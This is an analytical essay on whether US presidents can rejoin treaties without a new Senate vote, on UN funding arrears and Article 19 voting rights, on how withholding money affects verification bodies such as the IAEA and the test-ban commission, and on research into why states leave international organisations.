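No president has ever rejoined a Senate-approved treaty after the United States had left it. Presidents seldom left treaties that their successors wanted back, so the question hardly arose until Trump's first term. Galbraith's *Rejoining Treaties* was the first full study of it. Her argument runs as follows:

1. In practice, a president can take the country out of a treaty without the Senate.
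2. The Senate's resolution of consent is a separate act by a separate branch of government. Leaving ends the country's membership, but it does not repeal the resolution.
3. These resolutions typically contain no expiry date and no words that limit them to a single ratification.
4. They outlast the Senate that passed them. The Senate approved the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1965, for instance, and President Nixon ratified it in 1972.
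5. Presidents have already reused old authorisations from Congress, as the returns to UNESCO and the ILO show.
6. If leaving cancelled the resolution, one president could wipe out a decision that took two-thirds of the Senate to make.

She concludes that a later president may normally ratify again without a new Senate vote. She makes exceptions where the original resolution rules out a second ratification, where two-thirds of the Senate have since changed it, or where Congress has passed a statute that conflicts with it. The treaty must also still be open to the United States. A multilateral treaty with open membership usually is, while rejoining a treaty with a single partner requires that partner's agreement.

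Stephen Rademaker, a former senior State Department official for arms control, rejects the argument in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (Rademaker 2021). He sees a resolution of consent as permission to do one thing once, and writes that until recently nobody had supposed otherwise. If old resolutions remained valid, a president could again commit the country to defend Taiwan on the basis of a 1955 vote. Galbraith's side answers that Congress implicitly cancelled that vote in 1979 by passing a law on unofficial relations with Taiwan. But then the president would judge whether Congress had implicitly cancelled a resolution, and the courts might refuse to review that decision.

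He also compares treaties to appointments. The Senate confirms officials with much the same formula it uses for treaties, and confirmation resolutions have no expiry date either. He argues that, by Galbraith's reasoning, a president could bring back a long-departed defense secretary without a new confirmation.

Galbraith (2021) replied to Rademaker within a month, in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*. She argues that a new nomination needs a new Senate vote because, under the Constitution, the president first nominates officers and then appoints them with the Senate's consent, while the clause on treaties has no such wording. She thinks a president is unlikely to revive the Taiwan treaty, and she worries more about a president being able to leave nearly every treaty while successors can restore none of them. She also faults Rademaker for mentioning the returns to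 UNESCO and the ILO without explaining why treaties should be different.

One possible explanation is that Congress authorised those memberships by statute, and a statute remains law until Congress repeals it. A Senate resolution is not a statute, and could more plausibly lapse once the president has acted on it. The appointments comparison is also a problem for defenders of presidential power. If it explains why a president acting alone can leave a treaty, it suggests that rejoining takes a new vote, since a dismissed official who is reappointed normally needs confirming again. Galbraith's best point, about balance between presidents, shows why her rule would be desirable more than it shows that the Senate ever agreed to it. The legal question is open, and a president who relied on her argument would have a respectable case.

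The Open Skies Treaty would have been a good test of whether a president can rejoin a treaty on the Senate's original approval. The Senate approved it in August 1993 on two conditions, neither of which concerned withdrawal, and neither the Senate nor Congress had revoked that approval. Biden could have ratified it again without new approval on Galbraith's view, but on Rademaker's he needed two-thirds of the Senate or a joint resolution from Congress. Rademaker expected senators to resist a joint resolution because it would give the House a share in their power over treaties.

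Another idea was for Biden to declare Trump's notice void because it broke the 120-day law. Rademaker doubted that the other parties could accept this, and expected the Justice Department to resist giving up its claim about presidential power. Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, proposed that the other parties pause the treaty at one minute to midnight, before the exit took effect, and wait for Biden to take office. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, diplomats reportedly discussed this plan in Vienna, but nothing came of it. In May 2021 the Biden administration decided not to rejoin, so nobody tested any of these theories.

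### The climate convention

The next test may be the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the United States would leave, but under the treaty the announcement had no effect on American membership. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and its exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Trump can retract the notice until then, but the next president takes office in January 2029, nearly two years too late to retract it.

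*Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) calls it a legal grey area whether Trump could withdraw the US from the climate convention on his own. In practice, his legal position is strong. Congress has passed no law against leaving the convention, so even Bradley's view would allow it. Only the smaller group of lawyers who want the Senate or Congress to approve every exit would object.

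Sengupta reports in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* that experts disagree about how the US could return. Some think a future president could easily rejoin, and others think the Senate would have to vote again. Galbraith's argument fits the convention well, because the convention is open to every state and neither the Senate nor Congress appears to have revoked the consent given in 1992. Sue Biniaz, a longtime leading climate lawyer at the State Department, suggested reusing that consent as early as 2017, in case Trump left the convention in his first term. Opponents could try to block this route in advance, and by Galbraith's own reasoning, an act of Congress requiring a new Senate vote would be enough.

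If Rademaker is right, 34 senators could keep the United States out of the convention, and therefore out of the Paris Agreement, which is open only to the convention's parties. A joint resolution could bypass the 34 senators if it got past a filibuster. A president might also try to rejoin by treating the convention as an executive agreement, though Galbraith expects State Department lawyers and Congress to resist this.

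Even with no legal challenge, the return would be slower than in 2021. EconoTimes notes that a new member enters Paris 30 days after depositing its papers, and the convention has a separate 90-day wait. A president who began the process on 20 January 2029 would be back in the convention on 20 April and, if Paris accepts only states already in the convention, back in Paris on 20 May at the earliest. The return would also be less secure under domestic law. Obama's lawyers could treat Paris as an executive agreement partly because it built on a convention that the Senate had approved. A president who had restored the convention on a disputed legal theory could expect lawsuits over both agreements.

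### Russia, China and the United Kingdom

Russia's 1995 law on international treaties requires the state to leave a treaty by the same procedure it used to join, so if parliament approved a treaty by federal law, it must pass another federal law to end it. Both houses passed President Putin's bill to leave the Open Skies Treaty, and he signed it on 7 June 2021. In urgent cases the president can suspend a treaty first and ask parliament afterwards. The law that suspended New START in February 2023 left the decision to resume to the president alone, which made returning easier than leaving, at least on paper.

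In China, Article 67 of the constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, the power to ratify and abrogate treaties and important agreements. In April 1979 the committee decided not to extend the 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union, and the foreign minister informed the Soviet ambassador. Neither the Russian nor the Chinese legislature is likely to refuse what the leadership wants. The procedure puts an exit on the public record and delays it a little, but it is not a serious obstacle.

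British ministers make and end treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the Crown's name. Since 2010 they have had to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, and the House of Commons can block ratification. No such rule applies to leaving a treaty, but in the *Miller* case of 2017 the Supreme Court held that ministers could not give notice to leave the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would change domestic law and take away people's rights. Parliament passed the act within weeks. Leaving most treaties has no such effect, and in 2024 the government gave notice to leave the Energy Charter Treaty without an act of Parliament.

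### Whether leaving is easier than returning

| Agreement | Who can end it | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| US: Senate-approved treaty | The president, in practice; for NATO, only with the Senate or Congress, if the statute is valid | The president alone (Galbraith), or only with a new vote (Rademaker) |
| US: act or joint resolution of Congress | The president, in practice | The president, if the old authorisation still stands |
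| US: executive agreement | The president | The president |
| US: political commitment | The president | The president |
| Russia: treaty approved by federal law | Parliament and president, by federal law | Usually the same |
| China: treaty or important agreement | Standing Committee | Standing Committee |
| UK: most treaties | Ministers | Ministers, unless the Commons objects |

In the United States, leaving is clearly easier than rejoining only for Senate-approved treaties, and only if Rademaker is right. A president can leave such a treaty by sending a letter, but a later president might need 67 Senate votes to rejoin it. For other kinds of agreement, the president can both leave and, if the other parties are willing, rejoin. Treaties that go through the Senate, the most demanding way to join, may therefore be the hardest to rejoin. Galbraith warns that this would give presidents another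 reason to avoid submitting agreements to the Senate.

Under a 1961 federal law, a president needs either a Senate-approved treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way by international agreement. An AI treaty that restricted military systems would probably fall under that law. If its supporters had a choice, an act of Congress would be safer than a Senate vote, because the act could state that a later president may rejoin.

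## Withholding money while remaining a member

A government that stops paying an organisation remains a member, so the rules on notice periods and Senate votes do not apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), the United States owed the UN about $4.26 billion in assessed contributions on 30 September 2026. The United States kept its seat, vote and Security Council veto.

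### How members divide the bill

Every three years the UN's members agree on a scale that divides the regular budget among them. The scale starts from national income and gives reductions to countries with heavy debts or low income per head. No country pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and the poorest countries pay at most 0.01 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. The human rights group ISHR says the ceiling is meant to keep the UN from relying too heavily on one member. The ceiling has only partly succeeded, since the United States pays 22 per cent and China 20 per cent. Peacekeeping has a separate scale, on which the American share is 26.15 per cent. Many of the UN's specialised agencies follow the regular scale.

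The UN sends its bills in January and expects payment within 30 days. In 2026 only 55 of its 193 members met that deadline, though 143 had paid in full by 1 October, according to the United Nations (2026). The United States regularly pays late, partly because its fiscal year begins in October. The Reagan administration also began deferring some payments, and the government never caught up, so part of the money still arrives about a year late. The United States therefore owes the UN money for much of the year even when nobody in Washington intends to withhold it.

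Congress rarely allocates money to a particular UN body. It puts lump sums into a few accounts, including one for contributions to international organisations and another for peacekeeping, and the State Department pays the bills from them. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) explains that this gives the executive branch considerable freedom to choose which bodies to pay. Congress can limit that freedom by attaching conditions or forbidding payments to a named body.

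A member that doesn't pay faces few consequences. The UN charges no interest on late contributions and has no way to collect them. Global Policy Forum's *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* identifies losing voting rights in the General Assembly as the main sanction.

### When a debtor loses its vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed "the contributions due from it for the preceding two full years". The Assembly can let it vote anyway if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The test covers peacekeeping as well as the regular budget. For January 2027, the two preceding years are 2025 and 2026, and the American threshold works out roughly as follows:

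| Budget | Total | US share | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 2025 | $3.71 billion | 22% | $0.82 billion |
| Regular, 2026 | $3.45 billion | 22% | $0.76 billion |
| Peacekeeping, 2025–26 | $5.4 billion | 26.15% | $1.41 billion |
| Peacekeeping, 2026–27 | $5.1 billion | 26.15% | $1.33 billion |
| Two years together | | | $4.32 billion |

The American debt of $4.26 billion was about $60 million below this line. The official threshold will differ somewhat, because peacekeeping years run from July to June and the UN also bills members for its war crimes tribunals, but the UN reached the same conclusion. In September, after the United States had paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, a UN spokesman said the country was "no longer in jeopardy" of losing its vote in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $926 million to UN, easing its debt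 dispute* (the headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars).

Without those two payments, the United States would have owed about $5.09 billion, so it needed to pay roughly $770 million to keep its vote. It paid $827 million. The government seems to have paid little more than the rule required, though the administration presented the money as a reward for reform.

A year earlier, the analyst Eugene Chen estimated in his newsletter, casquebleu (2025), that the United States would have to pay about $1 billion during 2026 to keep its vote, which he thought highly unlikely. It paid at least $987 million, including about $160 million in February. His longer-term point still holds, because a debtor this close to the threshold has to pay about a full year's bill every year to avoid crossing it. If both budgets keep their present size, the threshold for January 2028 falls to $4.19 billion, and the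 United States will have to pay about $2.2 billion in 2027 to keep its vote. Chen expected it to lose the vote in 2027 or 2028.

In practice, Article 19 mostly affects small or very poor countries. *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025) listed four members over the limit: Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela. Afghanistan could have recovered its vote by paying $448,288. Losing its vote would matter less to the United States than to most members, because Article 19 doesn't apply in the Security Council.

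The Assembly has avoided applying the rule to a great power before. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than two years' contributions because it refused to pay for peacekeeping operations it considered illegal. The United States demanded that the Assembly take away the Soviet vote. Other members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, so the Assembly went almost its whole session without a recorded vote. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand. Its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, added that if others could refuse to pay for activities they disliked, his country reserved the same option.

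### UNESCO and the laws on Palestine

Two American statutes cut off funding automatically and give the president no power to make exceptions. The first, from 1990, forbids funding for the UN or any specialised agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state. The second, from 1994, forbids funding for any affiliated organisation of the UN that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood.

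On 31 October 2011, UNESCO's members voted by 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions, to admit Palestine. The Obama administration then cancelled a payment of about $60 million planned for November. It wanted to stay in UNESCO and repeatedly asked Congress for permission to resume paying, but did not get it.

The United States had provided 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget, or more than $70 million a year. UNESCO cut its planned spending for 2012 and 2013 by 29 per cent, from $653 million to about $465 million. The cut was larger than the American share, probably in part because covering the unpaid 2011 contribution had already used up reserves. UNESCO froze recruitment, reduced travel and scaled back programmes. It also set up an emergency fund, to which Qatar and Saudi Arabia each gave $20 million. Its members kept approving budgets that included the American contribution, alongside lower spending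 plans that assumed it would not arrive.

In November 2013, the United States lost its vote in the General Conference, the assembly of all members, under UNESCO's own two-year rule. Israel, which had also stopped paying, lost its vote too. But the United States kept its place on the smaller Executive Board, which supervises UNESCO's work between conferences, and the other members re-elected it in 2015. It owed about $619 million by the end of 2018, when its withdrawal took effect. It could not resume paying until Congress passed a waiver, shortly before its return in 2023.

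The laws were presumably meant to deter UN bodies from admitting Palestine. They failed at UNESCO, whose members voted to admit it knowing they would lose US funding. They may have had more effect elsewhere, since most other UN agencies did not admit it. Even an automatic law leaves the executive some room for interpretation. When Palestine joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 2016, the State Department argued that the Convention was a treaty, not the kind of organisation the law covered. Republican senators objected, but the administration continued to pay.

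### Withholding to obtain reform

Congress has also used money to bargain, and its two best-known attempts both won concessions. In 1985 it passed an amendment sponsored by Senator Nancy Kassebaum, who complained that countries paying very little could outvote the main contributors on the UN budget. The amendment limited the American contribution to 20 per cent of the regular budget, down from the 25 per cent the country owed, unless the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The difference was about $42 million on an annual bill of roughly $210 million.

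The UN could not easily meet Congress's strict voting condition, because the Charter gives every member one vote. In December 1986 the General Assembly agreed instead that the committee reviewing the budget should decide by consensus. In practice this let a large contributor block a budget total it thought too high. The Assembly also accepted a plan to cut staff by 15 per cent. Congress then replaced the voting condition with a requirement that the president certify progress on reform. In September 1988 President Reagan released $44 million of the withheld money and approved another $144 million for the new fiscal year.

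The second bargain came in 1999, when the United States was again close to losing its vote. Senators Jesse Helms, a Republican and longstanding critic of the UN, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, agreed on a law that offered $926 million, considerably less than the UN said it was owed. Of this, $819 million was cash in three instalments, and $107 million was money that the UN owed the United States and that Congress agreed to write off. Each instalment had its own conditions:

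- The first $100 million required the president to certify that the UN had not infringed American sovereignty, for instance by imposing taxes or raising a standing army.
- The second, $475 million and the write-off, required the UN to lower the maximum share of its regular budget to 22 per cent and of peacekeeping to 25 per cent.
- The last $244 million depended on further changes to budgets and oversight, and on lower American shares at several agencies.

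In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget to 22 per cent, which meant that other members had to pay more. They had already settled their budgets for 2001, so the American businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the difference that year. The Assembly reduced the American share of peacekeeping costs to about 28 per cent, not the 25 per cent Congress had required, and Congress changed its condition so that it could release the money.

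Both times, Congress settled for less than it had demanded, and the UN then got at least part of its money. Both demands were specific enough for everyone to see whether the UN had met them. The effect of withholding by itself is harder to judge. Many members already wanted a leaner UN in 1986, and the lower ceiling was easier to accept because other economies had grown. But few governments would have volunteered to pay a larger share without an American debt to settle.

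Helms-Biden did not end the arrears. In 1994 Congress had capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the budget. It raised the cap for some years but later let it apply again, while the UN continued to bill the United States for more than 25 per cent. At today's rate and budget, the gap between the bill and the cap is 1.15 per cent of $5.1 billion, or about $59 million a year. The gap was several times larger when the American rate was above 28 per cent and the peacekeeping budget was bigger. The cap accounts for only part of the present debt.

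### How the UN ran short of cash in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent shortfall comes from the Trump administration's decision to delay or stop payments. In July 2025 Congress approved the administration's request to cancel about $1 billion of previously approved UN funding, according to Pew Research Center (2025). In late August the administration asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid, including money for UN dues. The law let it withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considered the request. The fiscal year ended within that period, so the money lapsed without a vote. Together the two packages cut that year's funding for assessed contributions by about 45 per cent, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that lobbies for the UN. The group also says the United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025.

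The administration still pays for bodies it finds useful. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* reports that in 2025 the administration committed regular-budget money to only three organisations, including the ITU and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. An American heads the ITU and was seeking a second term.

At the end of September 2025, members owed the UN's regular budget $1.87 billion, of which the United States owed $1.5 billion. The UN had already borrowed its entire working capital fund, the reserve that covers gaps between payments. In January 2026 the UN billed the United States again, bringing the American debt to nearly $2.2 billion, and Secretary-General António Guterres warned all members of "imminent financial collapse", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The United States paid about $160 million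 in February, which AL-Monitor (2026) put at less than 5 per cent of everything it owed the UN.

An old accounting rule made matters worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even if it was unspent only because some members had never paid it. Suppose the budget is 100 and the United States does not pay its 22. The UN cuts its spending to 78, records the other 22 as unspent, and must deduct that amount from the next year's bills. It then bills its members for only 78, the United States again fails to pay its 22 per cent, and the UN receives about 61. After two years of non-payment by a member with a 22 per cent share, the UN's annual income has fallen by 39 per cent.

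On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly approved a four-year trial of a rule under which the UN returns only money it has received. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change would keep the organization running long enough to repair its finances. The same week he said there was no cash for the regular budget beyond August. He planned to save September's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

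The UN had already cut its 2026 budget by about 7 per cent from the year before and abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). The often-quoted 15 per cent cut was Guterres's proposal. A smaller budget helps less than it seems to, because it also reduces the bills of the members who pay.

The money that prevented a collapse came in September. China paid $641 million on the first of the month, and the American payments followed two weeks later. The figures for the American debt show how limited the relief was:

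| Date | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | $2.04 billion | $2.25 billion | $4.28 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

The United States reduced one of its debts, but the other grew by almost as much. In October, India told the Assembly's budget committee that members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, over 90 per cent of it owed by one country, and $4.1 billion to peacekeeping, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

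The administration says it is withholding money to obtain reform, much as Congress did in the 1980s and 1990s. In April 2026 it reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and abolished more senior posts, among other things. Unlike Helms and Biden, it did not name a sum, so the UN cannot know how much it would receive for full compliance. Congress has also held back 10 per cent of the money for certain UN bodies until the secretary of state reports progress on matters such as audits and the protection of whistleblowers. The State Department's inspector general found in January that the responsible bureau "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for UN reform.

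### Whether withholding replaces leaving or leads to it

Withholding money could make leaving unnecessary, because a government can save the money, show its displeasure and keep its seat in case it needs it later. Or it could make leaving more likely, because a member that has lost its vote gets less out of membership while its debt grows every year. UNESCO's history offers some support for both possibilities.

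The United States first withheld money from UNESCO in 1974, when Congress stopped US contributions over resolutions against Israel. It remained a member and resumed paying after UNESCO admitted Israel to its European regional group in 1976. The United States left at the end of 1984 because the Reagan administration objected to UNESCO's politics, management and budget growth. It was not in a long dispute over unpaid dues at the time.

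At first, withholding money after 2011 was a substitute for leaving UNESCO. For more than five years the Obama administration stayed, argued its case on the Executive Board and let the debt build up. In October 2017 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave, citing "mounting arrears", the need for reform, and bias against Israel. The United States itself owed the arrears, but they were growing by nearly $80 million a year and the law forbade the State Department to pay any of them. Leaving was the only way the administration could stop the debt from growing without a new act of Congress.

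Israel's supporters in the administration had reasons to leave UNESCO besides the unpaid dues. In July 2017 a UNESCO committee had listed the old city of Hebron as a Palestinian heritage site, over American objections. The administration also left the UN Human Rights Council in 2018, where unpaid dues were not the issue. It might well have left UNESCO even if the country had owed nothing. The United States gave notice again in July 2025, just over two years after it had returned.

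Of the three notices of withdrawal the United States has given UNESCO, only the one in 2017 came after years of withholding. The arrears probably made that exit easier to justify, and Obama's departure from office made it possible. At the UN itself, the United States has owed money for most of the past forty years without leaving. The obvious reason is that its veto does not depend on paying. A member seems more likely to move from withholding to leaving if it has already lost what it valued in the organisation, or if a law stops it from paying even when the government wants to.

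### What a verification body would lose first

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which is a little over €400 million a year. More than a third of that budget goes to inspections and related work, so if the United States withheld its contribution, the shortfall would equal roughly two-thirds of the inspection budget.

The agency would try to protect inspections, because its agreements with states oblige it to carry them out. But it could not easily cut everything else, because most of its members are developing countries, which regard its help with nuclear medicine, farming and power as their share of the bargain. It would probably first delay things that can wait a year, such as buying new equipment, improving laboratories and filling vacancies. After that, it would have to make fewer visits or take longer to analyse samples.

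Voluntary contributions are even easier to withhold. When the IAEA took on monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year and at first relied on voluntary contributions for most of it. A government that wants to weaken such a mission can decline to contribute without building up arrears or risking losing its vote.

American laws on Palestine could also force the United States to stop paying for nuclear inspections, even if its president wanted to continue, should the IAEA's members admit Palestine as a state. The 1990 law may not apply to the IAEA, which is not a UN specialised agency, but the 1994 law on affiliated organisations probably does.

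The test-ban organisation in Vienna has a smaller budget and a weaker claim to contributions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory commission, funded by the states that have signed, already runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Its budget is about $130 million a year, of which the United States owes a little over a fifth. A member that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving its bill loses its vote, which is a stricter rule than the UN's.

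In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, stopped paying for the commission's preparations for on-site inspections but continued to fund the monitoring stations. American agencies wanted the stations' data, whereas inspections could begin only if the treaty came into force. The United States thus chose to withhold money from the part of the verification system it didn't expect to use.

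A larger cut would affect the stations themselves, which need power, repairs and data links. The commission would probably postpone replacing old equipment before it switched any stations off. A station that is down on the day of an explosion can't collect the missed data later, whereas the UN can still publish a delayed report once the money arrives.

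## How far an exit can be predicted

A government asked to help pay for a monitoring network would like to know whether the other large members will stay. To judge this, it needs to know how often states leave, which memberships are most at risk, and whether a member that threatens to leave will do so. Political scientists have good data on the first question, but their findings on the other two are more disputed and did little to help predict what the United States did in 2025 and 2026.

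### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the fullest count of exits from formal intergovernmental organisations. A search of news archives found 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or three or four a year worldwide, with no recent increase. Because the number of organisations grew over that period, the risk that a given member will leave a given organisation has probably fallen.

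Exits come in bursts. The Axis powers and several other European and Latin American countries left the League of Nations and the ILO between 1935 and 1940, and Eastern European governments left several global bodies between 1949 and 1952. As a result, few years have had close to the average of three or four exits.

The count also leaves out many exits. During Trump's first term the United States left two formal organisations, UNESCO and the International Coffee Organization. A footnote in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) lists ten other exits from the same years that fall outside the paper's definition, including those from the Paris Agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and two arms-control treaties. Helfer's much broader count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties averages about 26 a year.

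The risk of exit for a single membership is the number of exits divided by the number of chances to leave. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) calculates this from an earlier dataset by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Each observation is one state in one organisation in one year, such as the United States in UNESCO in 1983. The dataset records 188 withdrawals in about 162,000 observations between 1945 and 2014, which is 0.12 per cent, or one chance in about 860 that a given membership will end in a given year. The later total of 387 exits suggests that the earlier dataset may have missed some, in which case the true rate is somewhat higher.

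### Which memberships are at risk

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild then ask which features of a state or an organisation are associated with a higher risk of exit. They use a form of logistic regression designed for rare events, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an exit while holding the others constant. They date each exit to the year the state announced it. The table converts their main coefficients into multipliers, so a value of 2 means twice the odds. If a range includes 1, the data are consistent with no effect.

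| Feature | Odds of leaving multiplied by | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| The largest economy in the body left the year before | 21 | 7 to 63 |
| The state's UN votes are one point further from the other members' average | 2.9 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| The body has the highest score for delegated powers, not the lowest | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| The body deals with economics, not security | 2.6 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
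| A majority can take binding decisions | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| The state scores 10 points higher on a 21-point democracy scale | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The government moved between left, centre and right | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| A party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| The body has twice as many other members | 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.65 |

(The paper itself says that the highest level of delegation makes exit almost four times as likely as the lowest, but the published coefficient gives 2.7.)

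These multipliers apply to a very low average exit rate. For a democracy whose votes are one point further from the average than usual, in an economic body that decides by majority, the four relevant figures multiply to about 29, and 29 times the average rate is 3.4 per cent a year. This overstates the risk, since the average already includes many memberships of that kind. Even at that rate, the state would have about a 97 per cent chance of still being a member a year later. Regressions like this are useful for ranking memberships by risk, but the predicted chance of any particular exit will almost always be low.

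The most dependable predictor of exit is disagreement with the other members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that a state whose preferences drift away from everyone else's has more complaints and less chance of winning a vote, so it bargains by more drastic means. They also argue that declining powers are more likely to leave because they want to use their leverage before it shrinks further, whereas rising powers can wait. This second argument is less secure, because Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild included changes in national power in their model and found no statistically significant effect.

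### Does a powerful organisation drive members out?

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that states are more likely to leave a body when they have given up control to it, which they can do in two ways. In "pooling", members let a majority take decisions that bind all of them. In "delegation", they hand work such as monitoring, enforcement or settling disputes to an independent secretariat. Either can leave a government with a policy it dislikes and can't block. Their example for pooling is Britain's exit from UNESCO in 1985, after most members had rejected its proposals on finance and projects. They expect the problem to be worse for democracies, where voters can punish a government for accepting such a policy, and their estimates support this. For the most autocratic states, neither pooling nor delegation has a clear effect on exit.

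Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas disagree, and say they have tested the link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals in several ways and found nothing systematic. Other political scientists reached much the same view by comparing organisations instead of individual memberships, using three measures of authority and looking at how often each organisation lost members. Majority voting went with slightly more withdrawals and delegation with slightly fewer, but both results were weak and disappeared when the researchers enlarged the sample. Disagreement among members and the lack of a clause for amending the founding treaty both predicted withdrawals much more consistently. The second finding may mean that members stay where they have a way to change the rules.

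Some of the conflict comes from the difference in method. Majority voting could push out the one member that keeps losing votes without making the organisation lose more members than others do. But the two approaches also produce opposite results on whether delegation makes exit more or less likely, which is what matters for any body with inspectors, because inspection is a delegated task. I would not put much weight on either result. Weakening an inspectorate in the hope of keeping members would mean accepting a definite loss for a benefit that researchers don't agree exists.

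### Nationalism

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between nationalism and withdrawal, although many commentators blame nationalist politicians for recent exits. They point out that nationalism is far more common than withdrawal, so most nationalist governments must remain members. Their data record whether a country's parties have nationalist platforms. The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi objected that they should have measured the leader's nationalism instead, because a leader can be more nationalist than the party.

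They answered that their theory is about states. Leaders have to deal with legislatures, waiting periods and sometimes referendums, so a leader's views alone do not produce an exit. This defence is reasonable for a study that covers the whole world, but weaker for the United States, where presidents in practice leave organisations on their own authority. The two researchers conceded that a leader's nationalism may matter more in recent American cases. The range for nationalism in the table runs from a modest reduction in the odds of an exit to nearly three times the odds, so "no significant effect" means the data are too thin to tell whether nationalism matters.

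Before 2025, knowing the president's party would not have helped much in predicting a US withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list 13 completed American withdrawals from formal organisations between 1945 and 2022. Seven were announced under Democratic presidents and six under Republicans.

### Whether one exit leads to others

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported in 2019 that contagion was one of the main factors behind withdrawals, but in 2026 they write that it is "not the norm". The numbers are consistent with both findings.

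The multiplier of 21 in the table applies when the largest economy in an organisation has just left. Applied to the average rate, it raises each remaining member's risk of leaving in the following year from 0.12 to about 2.4 per cent. In a body with 50 remaining members, that means about 1.2 further departures expected, compared with 0.06 in an ordinary year, so 48 or 49 members would still be likely to stay. Most exits involve a smaller state, so the multiplier seldom applies.

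Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give the example of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Britain left in 2012, and eight states followed by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. But Britain was not UNIDO's largest economy, so its exit would not have counted as a trigger in the regression. The eight may also have left for the same reasons as Britain. Researchers can't easily distinguish states that copy one another from states that share a grievance. Several whaling countries, for example, shared a grievance when they left the International Whaling Commission over its 1982 ban.

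Clusters in which one country leaves several bodies at once are more common. Canada left three in the early 2010s after an austerity budget. Still, there are signs of copying in the latest exits. Two weeks after Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, Argentina announced that it would leave too, and Just Security reports that Israel followed the United States out of UN Women and six other organisations.

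### What American voters think

A president might hesitate to leave an international organisation if voters objected. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran four survey experiments between 2018 and 2020 to test whether voters would object. When they asked whether the United States should stay in international organisations that sometimes fall short, 65 per cent of respondents said it definitely or probably should, and 35 per cent preferred to withdraw.

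Two of the experiments measured how much a candidate's position on leaving affects votes. Shortly before the 2020 election, 1,824 people chose between pairs of invented presidential candidates whose sex, race, experience and policies the researchers varied at random. Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who wanted to leave an imperfect organisation. Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely to do so, and independents 4 to 5 points.

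The other two tested whether a president can persuade people. In the first, all respondents read about an economic organisation in which the United States had tried and failed to get better terms. Some also read a sentence objecting that the organisation had reduced national security, worsened the effects of globalisation, or cost too much for what the country got. Support for leaving was 12 per cent among those who read no objection and 25 per cent among those who read one, and which objection they read made little difference. The gap between the parties was much wider, with 42 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats in favour of leaving.

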